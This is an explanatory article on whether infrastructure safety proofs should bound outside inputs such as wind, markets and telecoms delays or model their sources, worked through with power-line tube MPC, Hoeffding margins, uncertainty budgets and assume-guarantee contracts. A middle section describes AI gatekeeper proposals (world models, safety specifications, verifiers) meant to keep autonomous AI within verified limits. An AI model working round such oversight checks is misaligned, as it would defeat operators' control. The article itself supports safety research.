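# Bounding outside inputs or modelling the systems that produce them: markets, weather and telecoms in safety guarantees for infrastructure

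## What is the difference between bounding an outside input and modelling its source?

Power grids, reservoirs and telephone networks depend on things their operators do not control, such as rainfall. To guarantee that such a system stays safe, an engineer must assume something about these outside inputs, and there are two broad ways to do so. Bounding an input means assuming that it never exceeds a stated worst case, and proving that the system stays safe for every input within that limit. Modelling its source means describing the weather, market or other system that produces the input, and basing the proof on what that description predicts. The choice has gained new interest because some researchers propose letting AI systems act on infrastructure only when a proof shows their actions to be safe, and any such proof must include assumptions of one kind or the other.

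A controller keeps the frequency of a European power grid close to 50 hertz by raising and lowering the output of the plants it controls. Frequency rises when generators feed in more power than consumers draw and falls when they feed in less. Three outside systems affect the controller: the weather, an electricity market and a telecoms network. The output of wind farms depends on the wind. Power stations follow schedules that their owners have sold on the market. The controller's measurements travel over the telecoms network, which delays them and occasionally loses them.

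An *exogenous input* is an influence that comes from outside the controlled system and that engineers assume does not respond to the controller. This assumption is safe for wind but less so for a market, where traders may learn how the controller behaves and bid accordingly. The weather, the market and the telecoms network are the neighbouring systems that produce these inputs. A *worst-case bound* is a stated set of values that the input is assumed never to leave, such as "no measurement is ever more than two seconds old". The controller must withstand every value in the set, and the capacity that the operator leaves unused for this purpose is called headroom. An *explicit model* describes how the neighbouring system behaves and predicts its effect on the grid. The part of the input that the model fails to predict is the *residual*, which still needs a bound.

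The electricity market gives an example of a model and its residual. For years, traders in Continental Europe bought and sold electricity mostly in hourly blocks. *Exploring deterministic frequency deviations with explainable AI* (2021) explains that generators moved to a new output at the start of each hour, while demand changed smoothly. Suppose demand rises steadily by 2,000 megawatts in every hour of the morning, and each hour's schedule equals that hour's average demand. Generators then produce 1,000 megawatts too much just after the hour begins, match demand at half past, and fall 1,000 megawatts short just before the next hour. When the next hour starts, the shortage becomes a surplus and the frequency jumps. In the evening, when demand is falling, the frequency drops instead. The coupled European day-ahead market, where traders deal in power for the following day, switched to quarter-hourly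 blocks in October 2025, which would reduce the mismatch in this example to 250 megawatts. Germany had already introduced quarter-hourly blocks for same-day trades, along with stricter rules on keeping to schedule. According to *Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations* (2026), the regular imbalances shrank substantially but did not disappear.

With hourly blocks, an engineer who only bounds the effect of the schedules has to allow for a mismatch anywhere between minus 1,000 and plus 1,000 megawatts at every moment of the day. Modelling the schedules lets the engineer predict the sawtooth and bound only the remaining mismatch. *Data-driven model of the power-grid frequency dynamics* (2019) makes this split, with a deterministic term for the market and a random term for everything erratic. In the recorded frequency, values 15, 30, 45 and 60 minutes apart are more alike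 than values separated by the intervals in between, which reflects the market's rhythm. Other patterns recur at shorter periods and have nothing to do with the market, so a model of the market alone would leave them in the residual.

### A matter of degree

Modelling the source does not do away with bounds. Assumptions about an input range continuously from a fixed bound to a detailed simulation. Suppose a wind farm can produce at most 600 megawatts. A fixed bound, the crudest assumption, says only that output lies between 0 and 600 and may jump from one end to the other at any instant. A bound that varies with conditions is tighter. On a day when the forecast rules out more than 250 megawatts, the controller need only be ready to lose 250. A set-valued model, which computer scientists call nondeterministic, also describes how output can change over time. It might allow output to rise or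 fall by up to 60 megawatts in five minutes, without assigning probabilities to the permitted paths. A probabilistic model does assign them, so the engineer can put the chance of a 40-megawatt fall in the next five minutes at, say, one in a thousand. The most elaborate model is a detailed simulation, which computes the wind from pressure and temperature and then the output of each turbine.

The further an engineer moves along this range, the more they assume about the wind. The proof can use these extra assumptions, but its conclusion may fail if any of them is false. Once the assumptions include probabilities, the guarantee changes from "the frequency never leaves its limits" to "the frequency leaves its limits with at most a stated probability".

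Grid operators already use methods at several points on the range between bounding and modelling. They hold reserves, spare capacity that they can call on when supply and demand diverge. Colpani (2026), in a thesis that compares methods of sizing reserves, found that deterministic methods require the same amount whatever state the system is in, while probabilistic methods respond to demand and, less strongly, to the share of renewables. Some probabilistic methods combine a model with a bound by also keeping a floor, large enough to cover the biggest single failure the operator plans for. These tend to require more reserves than methods that rely only on the statistics of imbalances. The Belgian grid operator Elia used to fix its requirement once a year, but by the time of its *Study on the daily prediction of non-contracted balancing energy bids* (2021) it was sizing its needs every day from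 the risks it expected.

Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct, has a notation that puts the two approaches side by side. *Trustworthy AI* (2020), by the computer scientist Jeannette Wing, starts from the traditional task of proving that a system M has a property P. When M reacts to its surroundings, the prover adds a specification E of the environment, and the claim becomes

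E, M ⊨ P

or, in words, "in environment E, system M has property P". For the grid, M is the controller with its plants, P is the demand that frequency stay within limits, and E contains everything assumed about wind, schedules and late measurements. Bounds and models are both candidates for E. If every behaviour that the model permits also lies inside the bound, a proof against the bound holds for the model too, while a proof against the model may fail for the bound. This is the attraction of a generous E: the engineer need not get the details right so long as the truth lies somewhere inside.

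Bounding an input too loosely can make the verifier reject good designs. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) call an environment model over-approximate when it includes more behaviour than can really occur. Such models usually work well for device drivers and similar software, where the boundary between program and surroundings is clear. For a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, they expect so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice. Similarly, a sound grid controller might fail verification because E allows the 600-megawatt wind farm's output to vanish and return every second.

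### The gatekeeper design

Proposals for AI gatekeepers apply this scheme to much larger surroundings. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original thesis of a British research programme, describes a gatekeeper as an AI system that must understand the real-world consequences of another, autonomous AI system's actions and keep that system within agreed limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the underlying architecture into three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies either a proof that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to do so.

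Suppose an AI controller proposes to shut down two gas plants overnight because strong wind is forecast. The world model describes how wind, demand and the market might behave in the meantime. The specification might require that the chance of a dangerous grid frequency be less than one in a million. If the verifier proves that the plan meets this requirement, the plants shut down. Otherwise they stay on, or a simpler and more cautious fallback controller takes over. The world model is necessary, as Dalrymple argues, because a specification that mentions only the AI system's inputs and outputs cannot express physical harm, such as a blackout in the grid.

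Under Dalrymple and Skalse's definition, a world model must cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that bear on the specification, and these should be "if feasible conservatively overapproximated". A plain bound can meet this requirement. The statement that the wind farm produces between 0 and 600 megawatts represents its effect on the grid and errs on the side of caution. But because of the words "if feasible", a world model that contains only the best estimate also counts when nothing more cautious is feasible, and a proof built on it is only as reliable as that estimate.

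The formal version of the definition makes bounds and models cases of one object. A world model is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

where S is the set of states of the world, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. Δ(O × S) is the set of probability distributions over the next observation and state, and P(...) is the collection of all sets of such distributions. Given a state and an action, then, the model returns a set of probability distributions. For the wind farm, a worst-case bound is the set of all distributions that give no weight to values outside 0 to 600 megawatts. A precise probabilistic forecast is a set with a single member, and a forecaster who distrusts her own statistics will want something in between. The wind counts as exogenous if its part of the answer stays the same whichever action the controller takes. Choosing between a bound and a model comes down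 to choosing how large a set to return.

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models on six levels, according to how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

- Level 0: there is no world model, and assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the design of the AI system.
- Level 1: the world model is a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, and people test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular models made by humans, such as those in the scientific literature.
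- Level 3: the world model consists of one or more probabilistic causal models, possibly made with the help of machine learning, that human experts have audited in full.
- Level 4: a formal proof shows that the models are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: there is again no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

This ranking by trustworthiness is independent of where a model falls on the range from bound to simulation. An elaborate neural simulator of the weather sits at Level 1, while a crude set of limits on wind output that meteorologists have checked line by line comes closer to Level 3. Grid frequency cannot be guaranteed at Level 5, the apparent ideal, because the possible worlds include one in which every generator fails at once. One system can mix levels, as in the paper's example, which pairs sensors at Level 5 with much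 weaker models of social phenomena.

Elsewhere in AI, the phrase "world model" is used more loosely for any internal representation that a system uses to predict what happens next. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observes that such models predict well but often do not include the uncertainty bounds and operating assumptions on which a safety proof depends.

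Markets are made up of people, who are the hardest thing to put into a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and open to inspection. They propose a nondeterministic world model instead, which specifies a set of possible behaviours for each person, some of them perhaps random. The verifier must then establish safety for every combination. They extend the proposal to other highly complex systems. If it were applied to the grid, the modeller would not have to predict what traders will bid. The world model would admit every schedule that the market rules and plant capacities allow, giving a worst-case bound that still reflects some of the market's structure.

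An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated or chaotic to model adequately. The paper answers in part that a guarantee can account for the model's own unreliability. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a policy proved safe for n steps stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand and a step every quarter of an hour, the guaranteed minimum is about 91 per cent for a single day. No grid operator would accept that, so the model would have to be far better or permit a far wider set of behaviours. The paper also argues that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because a plan needs a model that is right only along the planned route, whereas a guarantee needs one that covers everywhere the system might end up.

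### ARIA's change of course

The programme behind the gatekeeper proposal belongs to ARIA, the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme's 2024 thesis listed balancing electricity grids and allocating mobile-network channels among possible early demonstrations, with targets for adoption and economic value. If the plan had held, it might by now be producing measurements of a gatekeeper working with the kind of controller described above.

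In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview from November 2025, Dalrymple explained why the agency had stopped selecting a team to develop the machine-learning part of the programme. Frontier models were improving so fast that he expected many of the needed capabilities to arrive without it. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, moves the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. The first application is now cybersecurity. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, also judges that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become "less likely", and turns the programme towards making society more resilient.

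ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, records that ARIA dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, which include grid control, and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. First-phase projects will continue to their scheduled end. ARIA's stated reason is that the pace of AI had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, so the decision is not evidence that a gatekeeper for a grid would fail. The revised thesis still names energy and telecommunications as later applications, and still describes a main controller with a runtime monitor and a backup. But no AI gatekeeper is known to be running any infrastructure today, so evidence on the drawbacks of bounds and models has to come mostly from the operators of existing grids, reservoirs and networks, who choose between the two without a gatekeeper.

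## How does a worst-case bound produce a guarantee, and what does it cost?

Robust control, the branch of control engineering that deals with bounded but otherwise unknown inputs, has a standard way to prove that a system will stay within its limits. The controller plans as if there were no outside input and corrects deviations from the plan as they arise. The engineer uses the bound on the input to calculate the largest possible deviation, and keeps the plan at least that far from the limits.

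Consider a power line that must not carry more than 100 megawatts in either direction. Every five minutes the controller can change the flow by adjusting a power station. Nearby wind farms, which it does not control, also change the flow, by at most 4 megawatts up or down in any five minutes. If x is the flow now, u the controller's adjustment and w the wind farms' contribution, the flow five minutes later is

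x' = x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 4

The nominal plan leaves out w. It consists of planned flows z and planned adjustments v, which satisfy z' = z + v. The real flow soon departs from the planned one, and the difference e = x − z is the error. Suppose the controller corrects half of the error at every step by applying u = v − 0.5e. Subtracting the planned flow from the real one gives

e' = 0.5e + w

The plan cancels out, so the error follows the same rule whatever the operator schedules. The engineer can therefore bound the error before anyone knows the schedule.

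In general the rule is e' = k·e + w, with |w| ≤ W and |k| below 1. If the error starts at zero, it is at most W after one step, W + |k|W after two, and W + |k|W + |k|²W after three. This geometric series adds up to W/(1 − |k|), so the error never exceeds that value. For the power line, the largest possible errors after successive steps are 4, 6, 7 and 7.5 megawatts, approaching 8.

The same ceiling follows from a single step. If |e| ≤ W/(1 − |k|) now, then

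|e'| ≤ |k| · W/(1 − |k|) + W = W/(1 − |k|)

An error that starts between minus 8 and plus 8 megawatts therefore always stays in that range. Engineers call such a range a robust positively invariant set. The real flow never leaves the band that extends 8 megawatts above and below the planned flow over time. This band is called a *tube*.

The last step is to tighten the limits. If the operator schedules no more than 92 megawatts, the real flow cannot exceed 92 + 8 = 100, so the line has 8 megawatts of headroom. The feedback may also have to correct half of an 8-megawatt error, so a power station that can change its output by 10 megawatts in five minutes can plan changes of at most 6, which leaves 4 megawatts of headroom.

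### The general form

Real systems have many states, such as flows, frequencies and water levels, so matrices take the place of the numbers. A clear recent statement comes from van Dijk, Heemels and Chanfreut Palacio (2026), in *Online Adaptive Clustering in Robust Distributed Model Predictive Control*. With x' = Ax + Bu + w and the feedback u = v + Ke, the error obeys e' = (A + BK)e + w. The engineer looks for a set E of errors such that

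(A + BK)E ⊕ W ⊆ E

Here W is the set of possible disturbances, and ⊕ adds every member of one set to every member of the other. The condition means that an error in E stays in E at the next step, whatever the disturbance. The plan must then keep x within its real limits shrunk by E, and u within its real limits shrunk by KE, the set of corrections the feedback might make. *System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC* (2021) gives the smallest suitable E as the infinite sum W ⊕ (A + BK)W ⊕ (A + BK)²W ⊕ ..., the matrix version of the geometric series.

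These methods belong to model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, measures the result and plans again. A fixed limit of 92 megawatts is stricter than necessary early in the plan, because the error has not had time to build up. Wang and Manzie (2020), in *Robust distributed model predictive control of linear systems*, therefore tighten the limits gradually along the plan. On the power line, the planned flow could be up to 100 megawatts now, 96 in five minutes, 94 in ten and 93 in fifteen, approaching 92 after that.

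Both approaches usually fix the feedback K in advance. Amo Alonso, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed and Localized Model Predictive Control. Part I*, choose it together with the plan. They build the worst case into each limit by requiring that the planned value, plus the bound times the total sensitivity to past disturbances, not exceed the limit. In the power-line example, a disturbance has its full effect at first, then half, then a quarter and so on. These sensitivities add up to 2, and multiplying by the bound of 4 megawatts again gives 8 megawatts. This method takes more computation, because the number of unknowns for each local controller grows with the square of the planning horizon, whereas without disturbances it grows only in proportion to the horizon.

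### What the proof assumes

The proof shows that the flow stays within 100 megawatts at every future step, for every sequence of disturbances between minus 4 and plus 4. This bound is its only assumption about the outside world. The disturbances need not be random or independent, and they may even depend on what the controller does, as they might if traders reacted to it, as long as they stay within the bound. The remaining assumptions are about the operator's own system. The equation for the flow must be right, the station must carry out its commands, and the error must start inside the tube.

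A controller that replans at every step also needs a guarantee that it will always find a plan, a property called recursive feasibility. Wang and Manzie prove this in much the same way as van Dijk and colleagues. The controller takes its previous plan, drops the step it has just carried out and adds one step at the end, using a simple rule known to keep the system in a safe region. The resulting plan still satisfies the tightened limits whatever the latest disturbance was, so at least one acceptable plan always exists.

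Frequent replanning is not always enough without this apparatus, even though each new plan starts from the latest measurement. According to Amo Alonso and colleagues, planning as though there were no disturbances gives some robustness, but in some systems an arbitrarily small disturbance can destabilise such a controller. Wang and Manzie give an example with three masses connected by springs and dampers. They ran such a controller against randomly drawn disturbances and picked out two sequences that drove it into a state from which it could find no acceptable plan. Under the same two sequences, the robust controller always found an acceptable plan and brought the masses towards rest. Because they selected the sequences for defeating the first controller, the experiment shows that such failures happen, but not how often.

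In many networks, the outside input comes from another controlled system, and the bound often comes from that system's own limits. For example, if a neighbouring region never sends more than 50 megawatts across the border, its effect can't exceed that of 50 megawatts. Hernandez, Baldivieso and Trodden (2016), in *Distributed MPC*, call this treatment of neighbours "sensible, yet conservative". The assumptions are also circular, because each region can keep to its limits only if the others keep to theirs. A promise to keep to one's limits if others keep to theirs is called a contract.

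A small example from the same paper shows how circular promises can go wrong. Two controllers each manage one quantity, and half of each controller's action spills over to the other:

x₁' = x₁ + u₁ + ½u₂ and x₂' = x₂ + ½u₁ + u₂

Each controller applies u = −1.5x. Acting alone, either one turns a deviation of 1 into −0.5, then 0.25, and so on towards zero. When both act and both deviations start at 1, each deviation becomes 1 − 1.5 − 0.75 = −1.25, where the −0.75 comes from the other controller. The deviations grow in size by a quarter at every step, so eventually each controller disturbs the other by more than the bound allows.

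Calculating the tubes reveals the flaw in advance. Suppose neither controller's action may exceed some limit U. Each controller then faces a disturbance of up to U/2, and with |k| = 0.5 the error bound is (U/2)/(1 − 0.5) = U. Correcting an error of that size takes an action of 1.5U, which exceeds the limit. Hernandez and colleagues prove that, in general, if every subsystem's tube fits strictly inside its own limits, the controllers are stable together as well as separately, and each can rely on the others to stay within their limits.

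### What determines the headroom

The 8-megawatt bound depends on the feedback as much as on the wind. If the controller could correct the whole error at each step, k would be zero and the error would never exceed the latest disturbance of 4 megawatts. A slower controller with k = 0.9 has an error bound of 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 megawatts, which leaves only 60 for the schedule. Without feedback, k is 1 and the error can grow by up to 4 megawatts per step, so after 25 steps it could take up the line's entire capacity. An operator who needs a smaller bound can therefore sometimes gain more by buying a plant that responds faster than by learning more about the wind.

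The headroom also grows in proportion to W, and a large enough W leaves no room for scheduled flow. With k = 0.5, disturbances of up to 50 megawatts give an error bound of 100 megawatts, equal to the limit, so the operator cannot schedule any flow even though no single disturbance exceeds half the limit. The calculation then returns no acceptable plan, so the operator knows that there is no guarantee.

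Van Dijk and colleagues simulated eight masses linked by springs and dampers, and compared a central controller that used a full model of all eight with eight separate controllers that each treated their neighbours as a bounded disturbance. They measured performance by combining deviations from rest with the effort of control. In two versions of the system with weak links, the two arrangements differed on this measure by about one part in a million. In a third version, with links at least ten times as strong, the separate controllers found no acceptable plan even at the first step. The test was demanding, because the first mass started at 98 per cent of its permitted displacement and more than 99 per cent of its permitted speed. Even so, the main effect of the bounds in these tests was to narrow the range of situations in which the separate controllers could operate, with almost no change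 in performance where they did.

A third arrangement combined the two approaches. Masses in the same group shared a model, while each group treated everything outside it as a bounded disturbance, and the controller could regroup them at every step. With strong links, it began with all eight masses in one group and soon split them into groups of three and five. It stayed within the limits throughout, at almost exactly the central controller's cost. Its guaranteed performance was far worse than its actual performance. The proven bound on how much its predicted cost could exceed the central controller's reached 0.015 in the strongly linked version, while the largest excess found in any of the three versions was less than 0.0000002.

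For systems between these extremes, *Nested distributed MPC* (Baldivieso Monasterios, Hernandez and Trodden, 2016) reports how much of the permitted range remains for the nominal plan. Its simulation has a row of four trucks connected by springs and dampers, each with limits on position and speed. The trucks at the two ends, which have one neighbour each, lost 2.2 and 1.8 per cent of their range, while the two in the middle lost 7.7 and 6.6 per cent. The paper attributes this loss to the design, in which each controller must withstand everything its neighbours are permitted to do and takes no account of what they plan to do. When the trucks shared their plans, truck 2 had to reserve only 0.36 per cent of its range for unplanned disturbances, which suggests how much a forecast can shrink a bound.

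### How bounds add up

A grid has many outside inputs, and their worst cases add up. Suppose 100 small wind farms can each produce up to 1 megawatt more or less than scheduled. The worst shortfall is 100 megawatts, when every farm is 1 megawatt short at once. A guarantee based only on the individual bounds must cover this case, even if nobody has ever seen 50 farms at their worst together.

The requirement falls sharply if the engineer is willing to assume more about the farms, namely that their deviations are independent and average zero. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then limits the chance of a large total. For n inputs, each between −1 and 1,

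Pr(total ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/2n)

With n = 100, the right-hand side equals one in a thousand at t = √(200 × ln 1000), or about 37. So about 37 megawatts of headroom cover all but one case in a thousand, instead of the 100 needed to cover every case. The inequality can be used without knowing how the deviations are distributed between −1 and 1, but this makes it somewhat conservative. If every value in the range were equally likely, about 18 megawatts would be enough for the same coverage.

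The saving increases with the number of inputs, n, because the worst total grows in proportion to n while Hoeffding's margin grows with its square root. For 10,000 farms and an allowed failure probability of one in a thousand, the worst total is 10,000 megawatts and Hoeffding's margin is about 372 megawatts. At that probability, Hoeffding's margin is smaller than the worst total only with 14 or more inputs.

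The one-in-a-thousand figure also needs a unit of time. If it applies to each quarter of an hour, it permits about 35 shortfalls a year. Tightening the target to one in a million raises the requirement to only 53 megawatts, just over half the worst case. These figures assume that the farms behave independently, which would not hold if a single storm front passed over all of them.

### The budget of uncertainty

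In optimisation, the set of outcomes against which a plan is protected is called the uncertainty set. Choosing between 100 and 37 megawatts amounts to choosing the size of this set, and Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim gave planners a convenient way to do so in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). They consider a limit of the form

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + ... + aₙxₙ ≤ b

in which the planner chooses the quantities x, and each coefficient aⱼ may differ from its expected value āⱼ by up to âⱼ. A fully cautious plan assumes that every coefficient takes its worst value. Bertsimas and Sim let the planner set a number Γ between 0 and n, the *budget of uncertainty*, and require only that

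ā₁x₁ + ... + āₙxₙ + β(x, Γ) ≤ b

where β(x, Γ) is the sum of the Γ largest terms among â₁|x₁|, ..., âₙ|xₙ|. If Γ is not a whole number, the next largest term counts in part. At Γ = 0 the plan has no protection, and at Γ = n it has full protection. The requirement also remains a linear one after some rewriting, so planners can solve large problems with ordinary software.

For the 100 wind farms every term equals 1 megawatt, so β equals Γ, and a budget of 37 means 37 megawatts of headroom. This budget gives two guarantees. The first, which requires no probabilities, is that the plan will succeed whenever at most 37 farms depart from their schedules, by any amount within their bounds. The second is that if the deviations are independent and symmetrically distributed, the chance of breaking the limit is at most exp(−Γ²/2n), the same expression as Hoeffding's. An operator who doubts that the farms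 are independent still has the first guarantee, but it doesn't cover a storm that moves all 100 farms off schedule.

Bertsimas and Sim tested the method on the problem of choosing the most valuable items from a set of 200 without exceeding a weight limit, when each item's weight might differ from its expected value by up to 10 per cent. Ignoring the uncertainty gave a selection worth 5,592. Full protection reduced this to 5,283, a loss of 5.5 per cent. With a budget of about 37, which protects against about 37 items being at their heaviest together, the loss was 1.54 per cent, and a sharper version of the probability bound put the chance of exceeding the weight limit at no more than 0.57 per cent. Most of the loss under full protection therefore came from guarding against outcomes worse than that. However, the test was built so that the weights varied independently, and infrastructure operators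 find independence the hardest condition to verify.

### Combinations that cannot occur

A budget excludes outcomes that are possible but unlikely. An uncertainty set can also contain impossible outcomes, and keeping spare capacity for them does not make the system safer.

Separate bounds on related inputs often allow combinations that cannot occur. For example, two wind farms that share a 60-megawatt connection can each deliver 60 megawatts, but not at the same time. If the engineer gives each farm its own bound of 0 to 60 megawatts, the uncertainty set includes a total of 120. *Compositional Synthesis for Linear Systems via Convex Optimization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) describes the general case, in which a joint set of disturbances is split into one set for each subsystem, and the combinations of those sets must contain the original set. They usually also contain disturbances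 outside it. Engineers accept this because each subsystem can then do its calculations independently of the others.

Impossible sequences over time arise in a similar way. In the system of eight masses, each mass can be up to 5 centimetres either side of its resting position and can move at up to 20 centimetres per second. A step lasts a tenth of a second, so a mass travels at most 2 centimetres per step and needs five steps to cross its range. The uncertainty set its neighbour uses still allows it to move from one end to the other in one step. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that their set does not require the disturbances to come from any consistent movement of the neighbours. They say this about a best-case calculation, in which the neighbours happen to help, but the worst-case tube around a single mass uses the same set.

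Grouping removes some of the impossible cases. If a shared neighbour is bounded separately for each of two masses, the analysis can place it at the left end of its range for one mass and at the right end for the other at once. Van Dijk and colleagues avoid this inside a group by giving the neighbour a single position, which determines its effect on every member.

In the power line example, a worst-case bound can reserve headroom for a sequence of changes that can't happen. With the slow controller (k = 0.9), a bound of 4 megawatts per step gives an error bound of 40. To bring the error close to 40, the wind farms would have to add 4 megawatts every five minutes for several hours. If their combined output can only range from 0 to 20 megawatts, they can keep this up for at most 25 minutes. However they time their changes, they can never push the error beyond 20 megawatts, so the operator could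 safely schedule 80 megawatts instead of 60. The bound on each step misses this because it doesn't account for what the farms have already done. To recover the other 20 megawatts, the engineer has to track the farms' output from one step to the next, which is already a simple model of the neighbouring system.

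## What changes when the neighbouring system is modelled?

In the power-line example, the operator had to leave 8 of the line's 100 megawatts unused, because nearby wind farms could change the flow by up to 4 megawatts in any five minutes. Suppose now that the controller receives a forecast ŵ of that change before it acts, and that the forecast is never wrong by more than 1 megawatt. The controller can cancel the predicted change as well as correcting half of the error:

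u = v − 0.5e − ŵ

Subtracting the planned flow from the real one gives

e' = 0.5e + (w − ŵ), with |w − ŵ| ≤ 1

This is the old rule with the residual w − ŵ in place of w. The error bound falls from 8 megawatts to 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 megawatts, so the operator can schedule 98 megawatts instead of 92.

Cancelling the predicted change uses control capacity. Without the forecast, corrections might use 4 of the power station's 10 megawatts, leaving 6 for planned changes. With the forecast, corrections need at most 1 megawatt but cancelling may need 4, leaving 5. The forecast therefore frees 6 megawatts on the line but leaves 1 less at the station for planned changes. The operator can reduce the station capacity needed for cancelling by including the forecast in the plan, as z' = z + v + ŵ, and letting the planned flow move with the wind. The station then has to act on a predicted rise only when the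 plan would otherwise exceed 98 megawatts.

If R is the bound on the residual, the forecast reduces the error bound by (W − R)/(1 − |k|). This reduction is largest for slow controllers, where |k| is close to 1. With k = 0.9, the same forecast cuts the calculated bound from 40 megawatts to 10. But a controller that is slow because its power station is slow may be unable to cancel the predicted change in time.

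The guarantee now depends on the 1-megawatt claim as well. An engineer can check the 4-megawatt bound against the size of the wind farms and how fast their output can change. The evidence for the 1-megawatt claim is usually a record of past forecasts, which is weaker support for a claim that must always hold. If the claim is false, using the forecast can be worse than having none. For example, if it predicts a fall of 4 megawatts and the flow rises by 4 instead, the controller has already added 4 megawatts to make up for the fall, so the residual is 8 and a line scheduled at 98 megawatts carries 106. If the same mistake happened at every step, the error would approach 16 megawatts, twice the bound without a forecast, unless the controller stopped using the forecast in time.

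### When controllers share their plans

Often the neighbour is itself under control, as when two regions of a grid each have their own controller. Distributed model predictive control, in which several controllers each plan for their own part of a system, states the choice between bounding and modelling exactly. Region 1 obeys

x₁' = A₁₁x₁ + B₁₁u₁ + (A₁₂x₂ + B₁₂u₂)

where the bracket is the influence of region 2. If region 1 treats the whole bracket as a disturbance, its bound must include everything that region 2's limits permit. If region 2 announces a plan, x̂₂ and û₂, the bracket splits into a part that region 1 can calculate and a residual:

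d = A₁₂x̂₂ + B₁₂û₂ and r = A₁₂(x₂ − x̂₂) + B₁₂(u₂ − û₂)

When the neighbouring system is modelled, only r needs a bound. With one joint model, a single controller plans for both regions, and neither region's influence on the other needs a bound.

For the row of four trucks in *Nested distributed MPC*, sharing plans splits the range held in reserve but does not reduce it. Besides a small reserve for unplanned disturbances, Baldivieso Monasterios and colleagues set aside 7.36 per cent of truck 2's range for a second controller, which responds to the neighbours' announced plans. The main controller still plans as if the truck were alone. Its part of the range is the same as if the whole interaction were an unknown disturbance, so it gains nothing from the sharing. The second controller does gain, because it can prepare for the neighbours' planned movements instead of reacting afterwards. If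 a newly announced plan leaves the second controller without a solution, it keeps using the previous one.

Hernandez and Trodden (2017), in *Distributed Model Predictive Control Using a Chain of Tubes*, measured the effect on control performance. At each step, every truck first makes a cautious plan that treats all coupling as a bounded disturbance, and sends that plan to its neighbours. It then makes a better plan that takes the neighbours' announced plans as given and guards only against departures from them. An extra constraint keeps each truck's better plan close to its announced one, which guarantees the bound on those departures. A designer can impose this constraint on a controller, but cannot make wind power stay within 1 megawatt of its forecast.

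In their simulation, the spring between trucks 1 and 2 was ten times as stiff as the one between trucks 2 and 3. All the trucks started near their limits, and the cost combined deviations from rest with control effort over 50 steps:

| Treatment of the other trucks | All four trucks | Truck 1 | Truck 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded disturbance | 6.3637 | 4.7977 | 0.0600 |
| Ignored | 6.3042 | 4.7702 | 0.0600 |
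| Shared plans, bounded deviations | 6.2798 | 4.7509 | 0.0600 |
| One joint model | 6.2472 | 4.7215 | 0.0600 |

Treating the neighbours as a disturbance gave a cost 1.9 per cent higher than the joint model did, and sharing plans removed about 72 per cent of that gap. All four methods gave the same cost for truck 3, which has weak links on both sides. Ignoring the neighbours gave a lower cost than guarding against them, but it provides no guarantee. These figures come from one run from one starting point. The differences are small, as they were in van Dijk and colleagues' weakly linked systems.

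A simulated grid gave a similar result. *Plug-and-Play Model Predictive Control based on robust control invariant sets* (2012) compares controllers for a four-area power network in which the load changes in sudden steps. Separate controllers were equivalent to a central one on one of the paper's two performance measures, but they differed in where the power came from. An area with its own isolated controller met a rise in local load by producing more itself instead of importing from its neighbours. Controllers that exchanged information while running behaved more like the central one. Bounding the neighbours can therefore change which power stations run, even when frequency is equally well controlled.

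A controller can also share less than a full plan. In *Decentralised model predictive control of recurrent neural network models* (Ravasio, Farina and Ballarino, 2026), each controller shares only its setpoint, the input at which it is meant to settle. Its neighbours treat any departure from that setpoint, up to the controller's input limits, as a disturbance. Sharing the setpoint therefore fixes where the disturbance is centred but does not narrow its bound.

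They tested the scheme on a simulated system of four connected water tanks and two pumps, with a recurrent neural network (a network whose internal state carries over from one step to the next) as the model. Over 300 steps, the two separate controllers scored 113.2 on the measure being minimised, 7.9 per cent worse than the 104.9 of a central controller with no safety margins. When the planned pumping rates reached their tightened limits, the real rates still had headroom before the real limits.

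The network's fit to held-out data was 90.1 per cent, but the disturbance in the proof includes only the effect of the other pump, not the network's errors. The theorem therefore applies only to tanks that behave exactly as the network predicts. To extend it to real tanks, an engineer would also have to bound those errors, just as the power-line proof depends on the 1-megawatt claim.

### Promises that depend on each other

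Ravasio and colleagues' bound on each pump is valid only because the other pump's controller keeps to its limits. Computer scientists define such arrangements precisely as contracts. In *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), a contract is a pair of sets of behaviours, an assumption A and a guarantee G. A subsystem fulfils the contract if all its behaviours in A are also in G. One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less, so an engineer can replace a subsystem with one that fulfils a refined contract without rechecking the rest of the system. *Formal Control of New England 39-Bus Test System* (2023) applies contracts to a standard test model of a grid, divided into three subsystems with separately designed controllers.

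The difficulty comes when the promises are circular. Suppose region 1 promises to keep its deviation within some limit P if region 2 does, and region 2 promises the same in return. Each contract is satisfied whenever its own region keeps to P or the other region doesn't. Both contracts are therefore satisfied when both regions keep to P, but also when both break it, and logic alone can't exclude the second case.

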